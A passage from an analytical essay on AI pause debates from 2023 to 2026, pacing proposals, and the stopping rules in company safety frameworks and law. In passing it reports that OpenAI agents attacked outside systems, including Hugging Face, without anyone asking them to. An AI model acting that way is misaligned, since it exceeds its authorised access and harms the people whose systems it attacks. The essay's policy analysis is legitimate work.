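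Companies' statements to investors matter more for this question than their statements to reporters, because investors are the most likely to punish a delay. Basu reports that Anthropic, in a leaked prospectus for selling shares to the public, warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. An investor who has read that warning has less reason to feel deceived if Anthropic later holds back a model. Altman said that OpenAI would put off its own share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions". He may have expected public shareholders to make such decisions harder. Alternatively, OpenAI may have been in no condition to list its shares. On the same day, The New York Times reported that senior managers had dismissed internal safety warnings, and that some months later OpenAI's models started breaking into other organisations'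 systems.

### Why the promise is often true

Many safety measures take little time, as the legal scholar Maarten Herbosch argues in detail in *Beyond the False Dichotomy*, a 2026 law review article. The article objects to the "false choice" between safety and innovation, and tests it on two opposite policies. The European Union's AI Act imposes detailed duties on systems that it classes as high-risk. A proposal in the US Congress, which the Senate struck out by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025, would have barred states from regulating AI for ten years. Herbosch finds that both would fail on their own terms. The Act restricts some uses more than existing law requires, yet leaves developers exposed to lawsuits under different national rules. The US proposal would have left courts in each state to apply old law to AI in their own ways, producing the patchwork of rules that its supporters wanted to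 prevent.

Herbosch's remedy depends on distinguishing substantive requirements from procedural ones. Substantive requirements govern what a system may do, how accurate it must be or whether a human must supervise it, and they can rule out whole techniques. Procedural requirements, such as keeping records of tests and documenting a model's performance, leave the developer free to build what it likes. Herbosch thinks procedural requirements burden developers much less and still do a great deal of good, since they give victims evidence and keep regulators informed as models improve. Herbosch therefore recommends that regulators rely mostly on procedural requirements, add a few narrow substantive standards, and attach both to existing law. Herbosch compares this to the Pareto principle, the rule of thumb that about 20 per cent of the inputs often yield about 80 per cent of the results.

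This is a sensible way to choose a first set of rules, but it doesn't remove the trade-off. Herbosch acknowledges a "small compliance burden" and accepts that substantive rules harm innovation more. The evidence on costs is also limited. Herbosch relies on a 2021 study for the European Commission, which predates France's proposal to bring general-purpose models under the Act. The study can't be used to estimate how long a test of biological weapons knowledge would delay a frontier model.

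A second argument concerns what happens after release. In a Brookings Institution commentary, *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*, Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025) call safety a condition of lasting innovation, particularly in poorer countries. They argue that people adopt a technology when they expect it to work without harming them, and that investors prefer predictable rules. Their main example is M-PESA, a Kenyan financial service whose security and institutional backing reassured users and helped it spread. To show the harm of neglecting security, they cite a 2022 ransomware attack on more than 20 government agencies that cost Costa Rica about 2.4 per cent of its annual output.

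M-PESA succeeded, but nobody ran a less secure version alongside it to see how many customers would have stayed away. The argument that safeguards speed adoption by building trust is still plausible, and it explains why the G7 leaders kept the word "trust" after they had dropped "safety". But it concerns how quickly people adopt a technology, and a safeguard could speed adoption while delaying the next model.

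The Center for Data Innovation makes a third argument, that progress itself improves safety. More capable models could help researchers find software vulnerabilities, attack their own systems to look for flaws, and study how models work internally. Holding back capabilities would also hold back these tools. The think tank recommends testing, containment and monitoring, none of which requires a halt. It also disputes the reason for wanting a halt. An Anthropic researcher had put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent, and the think tank replies that no data support any such figure.

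### Whether the argument covers waiting

Some safety measures consist of waiting, such as holding back a model until staff have built a monitoring system, or delaying a training run until the model's weights are secure. Herbosch's distinction does not settle how to treat these measures, because it sorts duties by how much they constrain a developer, not by how long they take. For example, New York's RAISE Act, which Herbosch praises as balanced, requires frontier developers to keep their test records, which takes almost no time. But it also requires safeguards against "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or more than a billion dollars in damage, and a developer that lacks them must either wait or break the law.

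Procedural duties can also lead to a delay later. Even if a law only requires a company to send its test results to a regulator, an alarming result gives the regulator grounds to ask for one. The Pareto principle, taken literally, leaves room for waiting too. If a fifth of the burden brings four-fifths of the benefit, the rest of the benefit comes from more burdensome measures, which would probably include a long wait before releasing an unusually dangerous model.

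Unlike the argument from low costs, the argument from trust can justify a short delay now for the sake of faster adoption later. But a company that delays shares the benefit with its rivals. Herbosch observes that one reckless developer can destroy public trust in the whole industry. Similarly, a careful developer protects trust in its rivals' products as well as its own. If five equal companies compete, the one that waits bears the entire cost of the delay and receives perhaps a fifth of the gain. It might sincerely believe that safety benefits the industry and still find that its own share of the gain doesn't cover the cost of waiting.

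Better tools from more capable models do not remove the need to wait either. A company may finish a model in March, use it to search for its own flaws, and learn only in June that it was unsafe to release. The tools would help if the company delayed release and kept the model inside its laboratory until the search was over. If the think tank is right that the danger is small, the delay isn't worthwhile. But that is an argument against pausing itself, and it would hold whether or not anyone had promised to avoid pauses.

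### People who say that safety slows AI

Opponents of regulation and advocates of slowing down often agree that safety takes time, but disagree about whether the delay is worthwhile. The critics in Revell's article warn that regulation could stifle innovation. Kraus quotes a summary of a 2025 NATO plan that accepts "some acquisition and procedural risks" as part of adopting new technology quickly. Amodei, by contrast, wants to limit the pace of development because researchers need the time.

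The promise suits people who want some regulation and need support from those who fear it. In November 2026, after elections brought in a Congress more willing to regulate AI, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, recommended light regulation that meets the main concerns "without sacrificing AI innovation". Any bill would have to survive a veto from a president who favours light regulation. An assurance that a rule would do little to slow AI may be the only way to pass it, so the promise could eventually lead to more pauses. But it also gives legislators a reason to leave out any rule that would clearly slow AI.

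### Two decisions in the summer of 2026

Public statements show that people voice a norm and when their wording changed, but not whether the norm altered a decision. The evidence for that has to come from decisions themselves, and the American government made two relevant ones within a month.

According to BGR, Trump was due to sign an order on frontier AI on 21 May 2026 but called it off hours beforehand, reportedly after his adviser David Sacks raised concerns. *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (binarybreakaway, 2026) quotes Trump as saying that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead". Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026) identifies the worry as American competitiveness. An order followed twelve days later, in June. BGR calls it a scaled-back version of the draft, whereas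 Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, calls the two nearly identical. Concern about speed thus delayed the order and, if BGR is right, may also have removed some of its content. Trump's stated reason was the American lead, not any assurance he had given earlier, so a president who feared losing a race but had promised nothing could have done the same.

The other decision went against the administration's language. On 12 June, ten days after the order that disclaimed compulsory licensing, the government cited national security and ordered Anthropic to suspend two frontier models, apparently Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) reports that Anthropic shut them down worldwide without advance notice. The government was thus willing to stop two finished products of a leading developer,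 despite having promised not to burden innovators. That promise had covered only "unnecessary" regulation, which made it easy to set aside. The case is weaker evidence about willingness to pause for safety, because the government acted through export controls, which are usually meant to keep a technology away from foreign users.

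## The debate over pausing AI from 2023 to 2026

People who fear that AI is advancing too fast have argued since 2023 about what to ask for in public. Some have demanded a pause, while others have made milder requests that more people could accept. Critics have accused the second group of making a real pause harder to get. This accusation resembles the claim that promising safety won't slow progress makes developers less willing to pause, except that here the reassurance comes from people who want AI to slow down.

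### The 2023 letter and the value of extra time

The Future of Life Institute's letter of March 2023 started the debate. Its signatories called for a six-month halt to training and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. They said they did not want a pause on AI development in general, only a step back from a dangerous race. So even the best-known demand for a pause came with an assurance that most work on AI would continue.

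No leading laboratory announced a pause. Sam Altman of OpenAI complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. Elon Musk signed it, as Grech recalls in *Dario Is Right* (2026), and announced a new AI developer, xAI, that July. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI since the 2000s, declined to sign because he thought six months was far too short. He called for an indefinite worldwide shutdown of large training runs.

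AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists many of the usual objections to slowing down. It may be futile, because powerful AI would arrive a few years later anyway. Persuading enough people may be impossible. Fast capabilities research may even help, either because it makes progress smoother or because safety research works best just before anyone builds the risky system.

Amodei's view that a pause made little sense in 2023 rests on a version of that last argument. He wrote that the question for its supporters was "what would you do with the extra time?" Models at the time could not act coherently in the world, and he compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

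Karnofsky disagreed with the factual premise in the autumn of 2023. He thought that researchers could already learn a great deal about alignment from existing models, and that security good enough to prevent the theft of a dangerous model could take years to build. Improving security and writing laws do not depend on having a more capable model to study. A defender of the 2023 letter pointed out that much of the policy work its signatories had hoped for did begin, but had to keep up with AI development that nobody had paused.

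If extra time is worth more as models get stronger, as Amodei argues, it will always seem wise to save the pause for later, and the best time to pause will be just before models become dangerous. Nobody knows when that is, so a company that waits for it has to be ready to stop at short notice on ambiguous evidence. A promise that safety will not slow progress would do the most harm at that point.

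### The case for conditional pauses

By the autumn of 2023, people worried about AI could campaign for responsible scaling policies instead of an immediate pause. METR had proposed these policies, which are if-then commitments covering a company's whole development process. Supporters included Karnofsky and an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the company's policy. They presented the policies as a better kind of pause, and their case rested on several premises that can be judged separately.

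Supporters of a conditional pause expected wider agreement because people who think dangerous models are far off would not expect to have to stop soon. One supporter suggested that a pause might start when, for example, a model can do 80 per cent of the tasks involved in copying itself and surviving on its own, with 80 per cent reliability. Conditions that are less restrictive and more obviously linked to harm should provoke less opposition.

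They also thought that companies and governments would give up future gains more readily than present ones. This is probably true, and it explains why a company might sign. But as in Kydland and Prescott's flood plain example, the future gains become present ones when a model reaches the threshold, and the company then has the same reasons to refuse to pause that it would have had in 2023.

A later pause might also achieve more, because researchers would have stronger models to study and clearer evidence of danger might persuade people to accept a longer stop. Karnofsky also worried that campaigning for an immediate pause would produce a bad partial one. A government might ban large training runs while researchers kept improving algorithms and chips, and progress would then be very fast for a time after the ban ended. Still, he thought, with little confidence, that a US moratorium on training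 models beyond the current frontier would probably be good if the public broadly supported it, even if enforcement was weak at first.

The Anthropic researcher complained that pause campaigners were vague. Anyone who wants a pause rather than a permanent stop, the researcher argued, must have some idea what would end it, and can ask companies to write that condition into a scaling policy. The letter's defender answered that a company deciding for itself when to resume faces the same competitive pressure that made it reluctant to stop. He wanted outsiders to decide, without presuming that the missing safeguards would ever arrive. His argument seems to me the better one for any company in a close race, although it supports conditional pauses with an outside judge as much as it supports an immediate pause.

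### The charge of dishonesty

Connor Leahy, who ran the AI company Conjecture, objected to the whole approach that autumn in a post written with Gabe. They had met many people in AI safety, investment and politics who thought that it would be great if progress towards artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can) stopped, but that stopping was infeasible. These people reasoned that asking for a stop would damage their credibility, so they should ask for something feasible and avoid outright lies. Leahy and Gabe called this lying anyway, because it predictably leaves an audience with a false idea of what the speaker believes.

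Leahy and Gabe claim that safety experts praised scaling policies loudly but kept quiet about wanting a stop. As a result, they say, other people told the two of them that they were a minority voice, and listeners concluded that there was an acceptable way to keep building larger models and so no need to stop. The post also accuses Amodei of using Anthropic's policy to make a moratorium look like the extreme end of an extreme position, an impression that experts reinforce when they avoid the view because it sounds extreme.

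Commenters on the post disagreed. One wrote that a person can want a minimum wage of $20 and campaign for $15 without being dishonest, as long as they don't deny preferring $20. Another doubted that most people at the AI companies thought all progress should stop, and feared that the proposed standard would lead people to respond to real disagreement with accusations of secret dishonesty. An animal advocate thought that other social movements would have made no progress without compromise.

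A more sympathetic commenter recalled a Senate hearing in May 2023. A senator quoted Altman's earlier statement that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, then asked about its effect on jobs, and Altman talked about jobs. After another witness remarked that Altman had not named his worst fear, Altman said it was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", without mentioning extinction. The commenter considered this a lie of omission, though the senator's question had changed the subject from extinction to jobs.

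Karnofsky's statements suggest that supporters of a conditional pause and supporters of an immediate one disagreed less than they seemed to. While promoting scaling policies, a form of conditional pause, he said publicly that the world would pause if everyone shared his views, and he put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI above 10 per cent. He also said that scaling policies were not enough and that regulation should be stricter.

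Listeners may still miss the admission. A politician may remember the policy, which requires nothing yet, and forget the far more demanding preference. Leahy and Gabe drew on their own meetings, in which they were campaigning for a stop. Nobody in the dispute compared audiences who had heard the milder message with audiences who had not.

### The employees' letter of July 2026

Three years later, the milder message came from inside the companies. Axios reports that on 4 June 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism. On 28 July, 1,134 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, and more signed it afterwards (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*).

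The signatories of the *Pacing the Frontier* statement asked the American government to back international work on the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately slowing automated AI development. They said that society "may need the option to buy time", but did not say that anybody should use these tools yet. Stan's article describes tools to slow AI "if needed". ABC11's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) omits this condition and says that the signatories urged the government to slow the pace of development.

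Some employees did want to slow down. Axios quotes Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who signed the letter: "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." *We Should Slow Down* (2026), whose author missed the letter while on holiday, proposes to "pull back on the throttle a bit" so that society can adapt. Leahy and Gabe would presumably have preferred a letter that called for a slowdown as plainly as these statements do.

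The conditional wording attracted people whose work a pause would stop. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The blog Noahpinion reports that Altman told reporters OpenAI had helped shape the language, and that the official accounts of OpenAI and Anthropic posted messages of support. Supporters of conditional pauses predicted this broad agreement in 2023, but it is agreement about preparing to slow down. According to Noahpinion, the letter implies that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would be seriously risky, and that building an option to pace is a good response. A chief executive could accept all three claims and still oppose every proposed slowdown.

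### What Amodei wrote

On 12 September Amodei went further than the letter, writing in an essay that companies must "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". The next sentence begins "Progress will still seem fast". His reasons for slowing were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and that a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside targets, including the AI company Hugging Face, without anyone asking them to.

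The two statements are compatible if they use different baselines. Suppose companies used to make one unit of progress a year, AI-assisted research would raise this to four, and pacing would hold it to two. Progress would still be twice as fast as before, although only half as fast as it could have been. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz makes a similar point in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, where he observes that the "fast" progress wanted by opponents of the employees' letter is extremely fast by historical standards but otherwise "not all that fast".

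Amodei says that safety and speed sometimes conflict, so his sentence is not a general claim that they never do. A reader who does not work out which baseline he means may still find the sentence reassuring.

He wrote that a coordinated strategy would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI", but that claim needs qualification. If one company were due to finish its next model in March and a rival in May, a six-month pause would move those dates to September and November. The leader would keep its two-month lead, but both companies would lose six months of sales of their new models. A foreign developer that did not join the pause and expected to finish in October would be one month behind the leader instead of seven.

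The claim about commercial advantage is therefore accurate for participating companies' positions relative to one another. The claim about the American lead holds only if China also slows down or the lead is longer than the delay. Amodei partly allows for this, since his plan ends with global coordination, and his November essay pairs it with export controls.

A promise that no one will lose their place in the slowdown is narrower than a promise that there will be no slowdown, but it could constrain a later decision in a similar way. If Anthropic's tests gave it a reason to stop alone for four months, an investor might object that Amodei had offered a slowdown without a loss of advantage. Amodei could correctly answer that he had said this only of coordinated pacing. The investor's complaint would be unfair, but it could still influence the company's decision.

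In November Amodei wrote that the industry must "slow down enough" to get through a dangerous period safely, and that pausing was "both infeasible and undesirable". The people whom Leahy and Gabe accused of lying thought a stop was desirable but infeasible, so they kept quiet. Amodei calls a pause undesirable too, so unless he is misreporting his views, he isn't hiding a wish for one. Anthropic's call in June for a pause mechanism is consistent with this if the company wants the mechanism for emergencies.

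Amodei's essays mostly describe a coordinated slowdown accurately, and the old promise remains only as an assurance about who will lose from a slowdown. That assurance has exceptions too. He says that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead. The company also delayed a training run that autumn without waiting for an agreement. His flat statement that pausing is infeasible may be the greater obstacle, because officials who oppose a pause can quote the head of a leading AI company.

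The word "pacing" adds to the difficulty. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, defines it as choosing the speed of development and compares it to flattening a curve. But Leicht complains that nobody has settled what pacing would involve in practice, so supporters can claim benefits that no actual mechanism would bring, and opponents can accuse them of wanting things they don't want. Pacing is easy to endorse while no one has to defend a particular way of doing it.

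### Endorsements and a challenge

Altman endorsed the call within hours, replying, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier". He also promised to give outside evaluators the access that Amodei had proposed. Musk replied, "Dario is right." According to Goertzel's *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* (2026), Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the call more cautiously. Parekh's *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (2026) records that Jensen Huang of Nvidia had dissented two days before the essay appeared.

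Two days after the latest call to slow down, President Trump called its premise a "sick conspiracy". Grech notes that by 17 September neither Altman nor Musk had defended the position they had just endorsed. Musk had by then supported two calls to slow down, three years apart, and had built a frontier AI developer in between. Such endorsements are therefore weak evidence that developers are willing to pause.

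David Sacks, Trump's adviser, told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down without asking for anything in return, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). He opposed a system of official approval and wanted product liability, the law that makes companies pay for harm their products cause, to discipline them instead. In a CBS News interview, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he said "I think this is becoming a panic" and suggested that fears of AI harming people were overblown.

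It is fair for Sacks to challenge a company that says slowing down is necessary. Amodei's company had already answered that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" without producing the wider deliberation that was missing. This is a good reason to want an agreement, but a weaker reason to do nothing alone, because a company can take smaller steps without losing the lead. Amodei wants liability alongside regulation, and Mowshowitz agrees that the incentives liability creates are inadequate alone. Liability is limited because a company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth.

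Other critics doubted the motive. The political commentator Dave Karpf accepts that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed to slow it. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) argues that the industry should not police itself. In a shorter summary, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf adds that Amodei was "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO". Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, allows that the call may be sincere but thinks a slower pace would also help the leading companies strategically, by giving them time to reduce the "overhangs" that advancing models create. Goertzel, in his title, calls the slowdown abortive by design.

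Karpf's point about enforcement is more damaging than the charge of self-interest, because a self-interested proposal can still be a good one. Amodei compares outside evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Banks listen to those supervisors because the government can punish them, but an evaluator who can only publish a report has no such power to make a reluctant company wait.

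Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 8 per cent in early trading on the day of the November essay, although Amodei had just announced a delay and a waiting period. This is weak evidence that shareholders do not always punish a company for slowing down, because many factors influence one morning's trading and these measures did not threaten the company's lead.

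### How much slowing would be enough

Lifland's objection to the November essay is mainly about how much slowdown is needed. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small", apparently with little help from international agreements. Lifland thinks this would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so he thinks a deal with China is probably necessary. He would pause AI research first and then negotiate. He would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as the United States could without losing.

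His group's modelling shows how little some visible measures would achieve. These are median estimates with wide uncertainty:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps to improve its successors | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |
| Wait of 14 days, kept up throughout the period of fastest progress | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

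According to the same modelling, postponing one pre-training run by six weeks delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. A company could therefore accept a delay that its investors notice and hardly slow its progress. Repeating a short wait for every model could matter more, even if outsiders barely noticed each one.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, disputes Amodei's premise that competent, fairly cautious companies can reduce the risks to an acceptable level, which would make a modest slowdown sufficient. Mowshowitz thinks Amodei asserts this premise without arguing for it. The same premise supports the race to the top. Amodei admits that Anthropic pulls its rivals towards better practices more strongly when it leads, and that leading also accelerates the field. That may be a reasonable trade-off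 if the best practices are good enough, but Mowshowitz considers them "woefully inadequate", in which case Anthropic is hurrying its rivals towards a danger that nobody is ready for.

In *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, Rao (2026) offers a different kind of argument to those who reject any slowdown: "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". The line adapts an old military maxim that rushing causes mistakes that take more time than rushing saves. AI Impacts' list includes the opposite idea, that faster capabilities work makes progress smoother. Which is right depends on what interrupts progress. If accidents and emergency shutdowns do, going slower could bring advanced AI sooner. But if chips and algorithms accumulate unused during a slowdown, ending it could cause the sudden jump in capabilities that its supporters feared.

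This is the argument for pacing that comes closest to a no-slowdown promise, since it offers a delay now in exchange for more speed later. It might win over a minister who would never support a delay for safety's sake. But it would give that minister a good reason to back only a 60-day wait, not the many years that Lifland thinks necessary.

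## What company safety frameworks say about stopping

An executive can endorse pacing in a post without saying when to slow down. In a safety framework, a company is supposed to state in advance what evidence would make it stop, what it would stop and who would decide. Frameworks are therefore better evidence of willingness to pause than endorsements are, although each company writes its own and can rewrite it.

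### METR's design and the Seoul commitment

The basic design comes from the responsible scaling policies that METR proposed in 2023. METR wanted each developer to set capability thresholds and safeguards, and to decide in advance how it would test for early warning signs and how outsiders could check that it had kept its commitments.

METR also suggested an escape clause. A developer could continue scaling if it believed that other companies' scaling posed an unacceptable risk and it had exhausted other ways of preventing that risk, including intensive campaigning for regulation. It would have to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it was using the clause and that its own scaling was no longer safe. It should also say that the catastrophic risks were immediate and that its own systems were among the causes.

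Few companies would enjoy making that admission. A no-slowdown promise makes stopping embarrassing, whereas METR's duty would make carrying on embarrassing.

It is hard to tell whether companies have fulfilled the duty, partly because METR could only recommend it. OpenAI's own escape clause, for example, requires a milder announcement. The duty also applies only to a developer that considers its scaling unsafe. In 2026 OpenAI concluded that a model called Astra had reached the company's highest danger level for cybersecurity, but OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the model's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, so by its own assessment the duty did not apply. Since METR's list of audiences does not include the public, a developer could also comply without outsiders hearing about it.

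Companies made a simpler promise to governments in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. They agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The text has no exception for competition. Sixteen companies signed at the summit and four joined later. Twelve had published frameworks by the end of 2025, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). Each company chooses its own thresholds, so how much the promise restricts a company depends on what its framework contains.

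### OpenAI's rule for halting development

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains an explicit stopping rule. It sets *High* and *Critical* thresholds for model capabilities in each of three areas, which are biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. When a model reaches *High*, OpenAI will not release it until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. When a model reaches *Critical*, the company promises to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

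On its own, the clause would let training resume once engineers had specified the safeguards a model needed, even if they had not installed them. OpenAI presumably meant to require both, since other passages require working safeguards during development. But it wrote the rule before it had a model that needed these safeguards, and it expected to update the framework before it built one.

OpenAI had built Astra before it finished rewriting its safety framework. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, that it could not rule out Critical abilities in the model. Eleven days later it was still rewriting the framework, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

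OpenAI paused only part of its work on Astra. After other OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems, it paused some training for two weeks, then held back its largest planned training run while smaller-scale work continued. That run had already restarted, on 28 August, when OpenAI formally confirmed on 1 September that Astra met the Critical threshold, the finding that requires a halt. It released the model two days later. OpenAI can fairly reply that it acted on a suspicion, which is more cautious than waiting for a finding, and that the new safeguards were in place by the time it confirmed this. Still, few people who read "halt further development" in 2025 would have expected a selective stop of a few weeks. Some had expected a halt even earlier. Fortune (2026) reported in July that safety experts thought the models in the Hugging Face incident might already have crossed the Critical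 threshold.

The trigger for self-improving AI could come late for a different reason. One of OpenAI's two tests is whether models improve as much as they did from o1 to o3 in a fifth of the time such progress took in 2024 (four weeks, for example), and keep up that pace for several months. A company that waited three months to confirm a four-week pace would gain about three generations of models before it had to stop. The other test, a research agent better than any human scientist, might apply sooner, but people could argue for months about whether an agent had passed it.

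OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, reviews the test results and recommends what to do. The company's leadership can accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI tightened this arrangement for training runs in September 2026. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (Reinforcement learning is the part of post-training that rewards good outputs.) A Chinese news report by 卜, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the process. A colleague from another team looks for flaws in the safety argument and writes a dissent. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody answers a high-priority alert in time.

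Under the 2025 rule, people who want to stop have to persuade the leadership. Individual vetoes shift that burden to people who want to continue, who have to persuade everyone. This is a large change on paper, though OpenAI describes these as initial guidelines and is still turning them into a framework.

OpenAI may also relax its safeguard requirements for a kind of capability if it can rigorously confirm that a competitor has released a High or Critical system of that kind without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. Fortune (2025) noted that before this revision, OpenAI had said it would not release any model above "medium" risk.

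A company could use this clause much more comfortably than METR's. METR wanted a developer to declare that its scaling was unsafe, whereas OpenAI would declare that its adjustment had made little difference. The requirement to stay more protective than the rival is also a weaker safeguard than it seems. If a rival's safeguards blocked 20 per cent of dangerous requests and OpenAI's blocked 90 per cent, OpenAI could drop to 25 per cent and still be more protective. Only the judgment about overall risk would prevent that, and OpenAI makes that judgment itself.

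### Meta, Google DeepMind and xAI

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced an earlier policy in April 2026, covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. If Meta finds that a model would "substantially contribute" to a scenario that could end in catastrophe, it "would deploy or develop the model when" it has defined, implemented and validated safeguards. This wording covers training as well as release, but Meta only describes when it would go ahead, so readers have to infer the promise to stop.

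Meta's old policy required it to halt development only for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome. Once a rival had released an equally dangerous model, Meta's model would no longer meet that condition, and the duty to stop would lapse without anyone having to announce an exception. The new wording removes this problem because two models can both contribute substantially to the same attack.

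The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk decide which threshold a model has reached, and either may approve its release, ask for more tests or require more safeguards. The director works under the officer's supervision, so the officer would probably prevail in a disagreement. The board oversees compliance more generally.

Google DeepMind has revised its *Frontier Safety Framework* three times since 2024. The 2026 version identifies levels of capability at which a model could do severe harm without further safeguards (Google DeepMind, 2026). In the first version, the company said that if a model reached a warning level before its safeguards were ready, it would put deployment or development on hold or adopt additional protocols, so a hold was optional. Under the 2025 versions, a model at one of the critical levels could be released generally only after an internal governance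 body had accepted the argument that it was safe. The September 2025 revision added "explicit determinations of risk acceptability" (Google DeepMind, 2025), and the April 2026 revision added another set of capability levels and a section on governance. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis in the Frontier Risk newsletter, calls the update an improvement but finds that the governance section is thin and that the company still relies on its own judgment, with little accountability to outsiders.

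xAI has promised the least about stopping. In METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, eight of twelve companies have conditions for halting development, and xAI is one of the four that do not, with Amazon, Cohere and Naver. The policy that xAI published in August 2025 concentrates on release. Its main test for biological and chemical weapons is that a model should answer fewer than one in twenty restricted questions. A developer can pass by training the model to refuse, so the test limits what users can extract and not what the model is able to do. xAI also wrote that it might temporarily shut down a system whose continued operation would make a catastrophe materially more likely. That would stop a finished model, but it would not stop xAI from training the next one.

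### How twelve frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues, who work at the nonprofit SaferAI, graded the twelve frameworks in December 2025. They used 65 weighted criteria, drawn from established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power and from newer practice in AI. For each company and criterion, they recorded a score, the passages that supported it, their reasons and a suggested improvement, so anyone can check the 780 judgments. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent.

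| Part of the framework | Median score | Best practice found across companies |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governing decisions | 20% | 75% |

One criterion is whether a company has committed to pausing development when it cannot control the risk. Four companies shared the highest score, 50 per cent, and the other eight scored 25 per cent or less. METR found halting conditions at eight companies, so unless the frameworks changed much between the two reviews, at least four companies have such conditions and still scored 25 per cent or less. The two findings are compatible because METR recorded whether a condition existed, while the graders assessed how firmly it bound the company. Most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" when they discuss pausing, and often do not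 specify who makes the final decision or holds a veto.

These scores rate written policies, so a company might stop more or less readily than its score suggests. The graders also acknowledge that scoring involves subjective judgment. They compare a young field with industries that learned from decades of accidents, so a low score isn't surprising in itself.

The ranking is also already out of date. Google DeepMind and Meta have new versions of their frameworks, and Anthropic, which ranked first, has withdrawn its commitment to pause. OpenAI has kept its 2025 framework but added other documents, including the *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, which explains how the company's practices match new legal requirements.

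### What the law requires

European rules come closest to a duty to stop. A company that signs the European Union's code of practice agrees, under Measure 4.2, to keep developing, selling or using a model only if it has determined that the model's systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or may soon become so, the company must add safeguards and reassess the risks before proceeding. Where necessary, it must restrict the model, withhold it or withdraw it from the market.

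This resembles the Seoul promise, except that signatories submit their frameworks to a regulator, the EU's AI Office, which can question them. Signatories still write their own criteria for acceptable risk, so a company with a high tolerance for risk would seldom have to stop. The code is also only one way of complying with the AI Act. In 2025 Meta declined to sign it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

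California's SB 53 sets no threshold at which a developer must stop. It requires safety frameworks that also cover the internal use of models, and it penalizes developers that break their own frameworks. Stelling and colleagues put the maximum fine at $1 million per violation and note that nobody yet knows what would count as a violation. In the earlier invented example, where each week of delay cost $20 million, the maximum fine would equal the cost of about eight hours of delay. The publicity from a court case could affect developers more than the fine.

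Punishing companies for breaking their safety promises gives them an incentive to make weaker ones, because they draft the promises themselves. If a developer writes "we may consider a pause" instead of "we will halt training", it can keep training without violating its policy, as long as it has considered a pause.

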